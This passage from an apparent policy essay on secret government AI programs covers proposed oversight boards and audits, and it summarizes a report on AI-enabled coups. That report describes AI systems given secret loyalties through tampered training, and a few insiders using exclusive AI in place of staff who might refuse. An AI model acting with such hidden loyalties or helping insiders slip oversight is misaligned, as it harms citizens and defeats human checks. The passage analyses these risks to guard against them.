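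4. Audit and risk monitoring: auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for weaknesses in the safety work. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. It would have no part in managing the risks, so it would have less reason to play them down.
5. A geopolitics division: analysts would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of model weights or an attempted coup inside the project.
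6. A verification project: a national laboratory would develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty. It could work under looser secrecy than the rest, which would let other countries help.
7. A plan for automated research: the board would limit how much authority AI systems had and how far they could speed up the project. If AI made research 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

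The board is the most valuable of these safeguards because it could stop the project, while the nuclear weapons board can only make recommendations. But a president could begin a secret project under existing powers without ever asking Congress for a board, or ask only later. The geopolitics division addresses the problem behind the missile gap. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the people building the AI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

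Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before the project can train them. The project would then have to stop, perhaps for a long time, to follow the rules. A government that started the project to beat a rival would be strongly tempted to accept a weaker safety case instead.

### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

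Most of these features protect against accidents. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought report, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The report is about AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Their argument starts with the fact that every ruler needs help. A general who wants to seize power has to persuade soldiers to obey, and a president who wants to rule illegally needs civil servants to go along with it. Those soldiers and civil servants can refuse or tell someone. AI could do their work without refusing. This would be especially dangerous if AI systems were openly loyal to one leader, if they were secretly loyal to someone who had tampered with their training, or if a few people had exclusive access to AI much better than everyone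 else's.

Exclusive access could come about in stages. Rising costs or a government takeover reduce the number of leading projects. Inside a remaining project, leaders restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few people on security grounds. AI then replaces the researchers, who had still needed access to do their jobs. A handful of people would then control AI systems that are the world's best hackers and strategists, without colleagues who might report them.

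A rough calculation shows how large such a workforce could be. Davidson and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that speed. The 300,000 H100-equivalents that $9 billion might buy would perform about 2.4 × 10^20 operations a second. If an AI system needed 10^15 operations a second to match one person, the chips could run 240,000 of them continuously. Estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, so the figure could be anywhere from 2,400 to 24 million. Today's models are not good enough at everything for each copy to count as a human expert, but a secret program could become dangerous without having the world's largest data center.

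A hidden state lead makes this risk worse. Auditors looking for secret loyalties need AI tools about as capable as the models they are checking, and nobody outside the program would have them. The program's leaders could also conceal how capable their models were. But if the armed forces still consist mainly of people, anyone plotting a coup must persuade or defeat them, and a secret program with a few dozen staff might find that difficult even with excellent plans from an AI.

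Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single central project unless other risks made it necessary. If a government created one anyway, they would want four safeguards:

- The government would centralize as little as possible, for example by working with companies instead of nationalizing them.
- Several parts of government would oversee the project, including legislators and courts, and ideally allied countries would too.
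- Formal rules would require the AI to follow the law and forbid its use for anyone's personal or party advantage.
- No single official could make the biggest decisions alone.

Any leading project could adopt technical safeguards. Two people would review every change to the code that trains a model, and the project would log how people used versions of the model without guardrails. After training, staff would store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several places, so that anyone could detect later tampering. These measures have to work against the project's most senior people, who could order junior staff to switch them off.

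NSPM-11 supports some of these safeguards and weakens others. It tells agencies to buy models from several vendors, as Forethought recommends, and forbids vendors to change a system significantly without the government's knowledge, which would make it harder for a company to plant a secret loyalty. But it also requires that no company be able to disable a system that national security staff depend on. Davidson and colleagues had counted on contracts with companies as one of the safeguards that a government could not remove alone. Under this requirement, a company could not turn off such a system if a president misused it.

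That rule makes sense, because no army wants a supplier that can turn off its equipment during a war. Congress could keep the rule and still protect against a coup by requiring two officials from different agencies to approve the most dangerous uses.

### Whether a state program would be safer

Some people would rather have a government build the most dangerous AI. A single state project could set one standard for when to pause, and its leaders wouldn't have to worry that a less careful company would overtake them. It would have no customers or investors to please. It could also protect its weights better, since RAND has found that companies may be unable to keep out the most capable states without government help. Davidson and colleagues accept that a central project might reduce racing and spend more on safety, but they think the risk of a coup is a strong reason against it.

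American nuclear programs have a mixed safety record, so government ownership evidently did not determine how safe the work was. The Navy has run reactors at sea since the 1950s without a known reactor accident, and much of that work is secret. The factories that made nuclear weapons were also secret and had no commercial competitors, but they badly polluted their surroundings. The Navy gave its reactor office strict control over training and design, while the weapons plants largely regulated themselves. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after the failures at those plants became public.

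Government programs can also fail to keep their secrets. The Manhattan Project guarded its work closely, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the bomb. The NSA lost control of its EternalBlue hacking tool. A state program would probably protect its model weights better than the labs did in 2025, but it would also attract the world's best spies.

Government programs also face pressure to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken fears about German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. In NSPM-11, Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" and wants frontier models to reach national security staff "without delay". Officials who believe they are racing China may take the same risks as executives who believe they are racing another company.

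The argument that a state program would end the race among the labs also fails if the program stays secret. The race ends only if the labs stop, and a government could hardly arrange that without anyone noticing. A hidden program running beside them would be another competitor, and no lab could coordinate with it. The case for a state program is therefore much stronger when the public knows the program exists and only its methods are secret. Congress could then create the board by name, and outside experts would know whom to offer help.

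### Defenses that work whoever leads

None of these channels reaches a rival's program. NSPM-11 orders US intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI. That work may reveal a rival's program but cannot make it pause. Governments can, however, make their own countries harder to attack even if they don't know who is ahead.

Repairing software faster is the most obvious defense. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of secret software flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders would independently find about 5.7 percent of them in a year. At that rate, about half of a rival's collection would still be secret after 12 years. If defenders with good AI could find half of the flaws each year, it would take only one year to reach that point, though owners would still have to install the repairs.

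The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), also from June, should help by setting new rules for national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*, the memorandum lets the NSA's director issue emergency orders to every agency that runs one of these systems. It also sets deadlines of 30 to 120 days for work that includes incident reporting and keeping an inventory of the systems. The inventory matters because agencies can't repair computers they have forgotten. Hospitals, water companies and most businesses are outside these rules and would need the same discipline.

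Newer encryption protects against a hidden lead in code-breaking, and a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why delay is costly. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years its owner needs to switch to better encryption, and *z* the years until an enemy can break the old kind. The owner has a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

An enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them later, so messages that must stay secret for 10 years are already at risk if switching to new encryption takes two years and an attack is 11 years away. If a secret program can already break the old encryption, the time until an attack, *z*, is zero. Switching can't protect the messages that program has already recorded, but each month sooner the switch is finished protects another month of new messages.

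The newer American standards might also contain a weakness that some agency has found and kept secret. An organization can reduce that risk by using an old method and a new one together, so an attacker has to break both. It should also be able to replace either one quickly, since the first public sign of a hidden lead in code-breaking may be an urgent instruction to switch.
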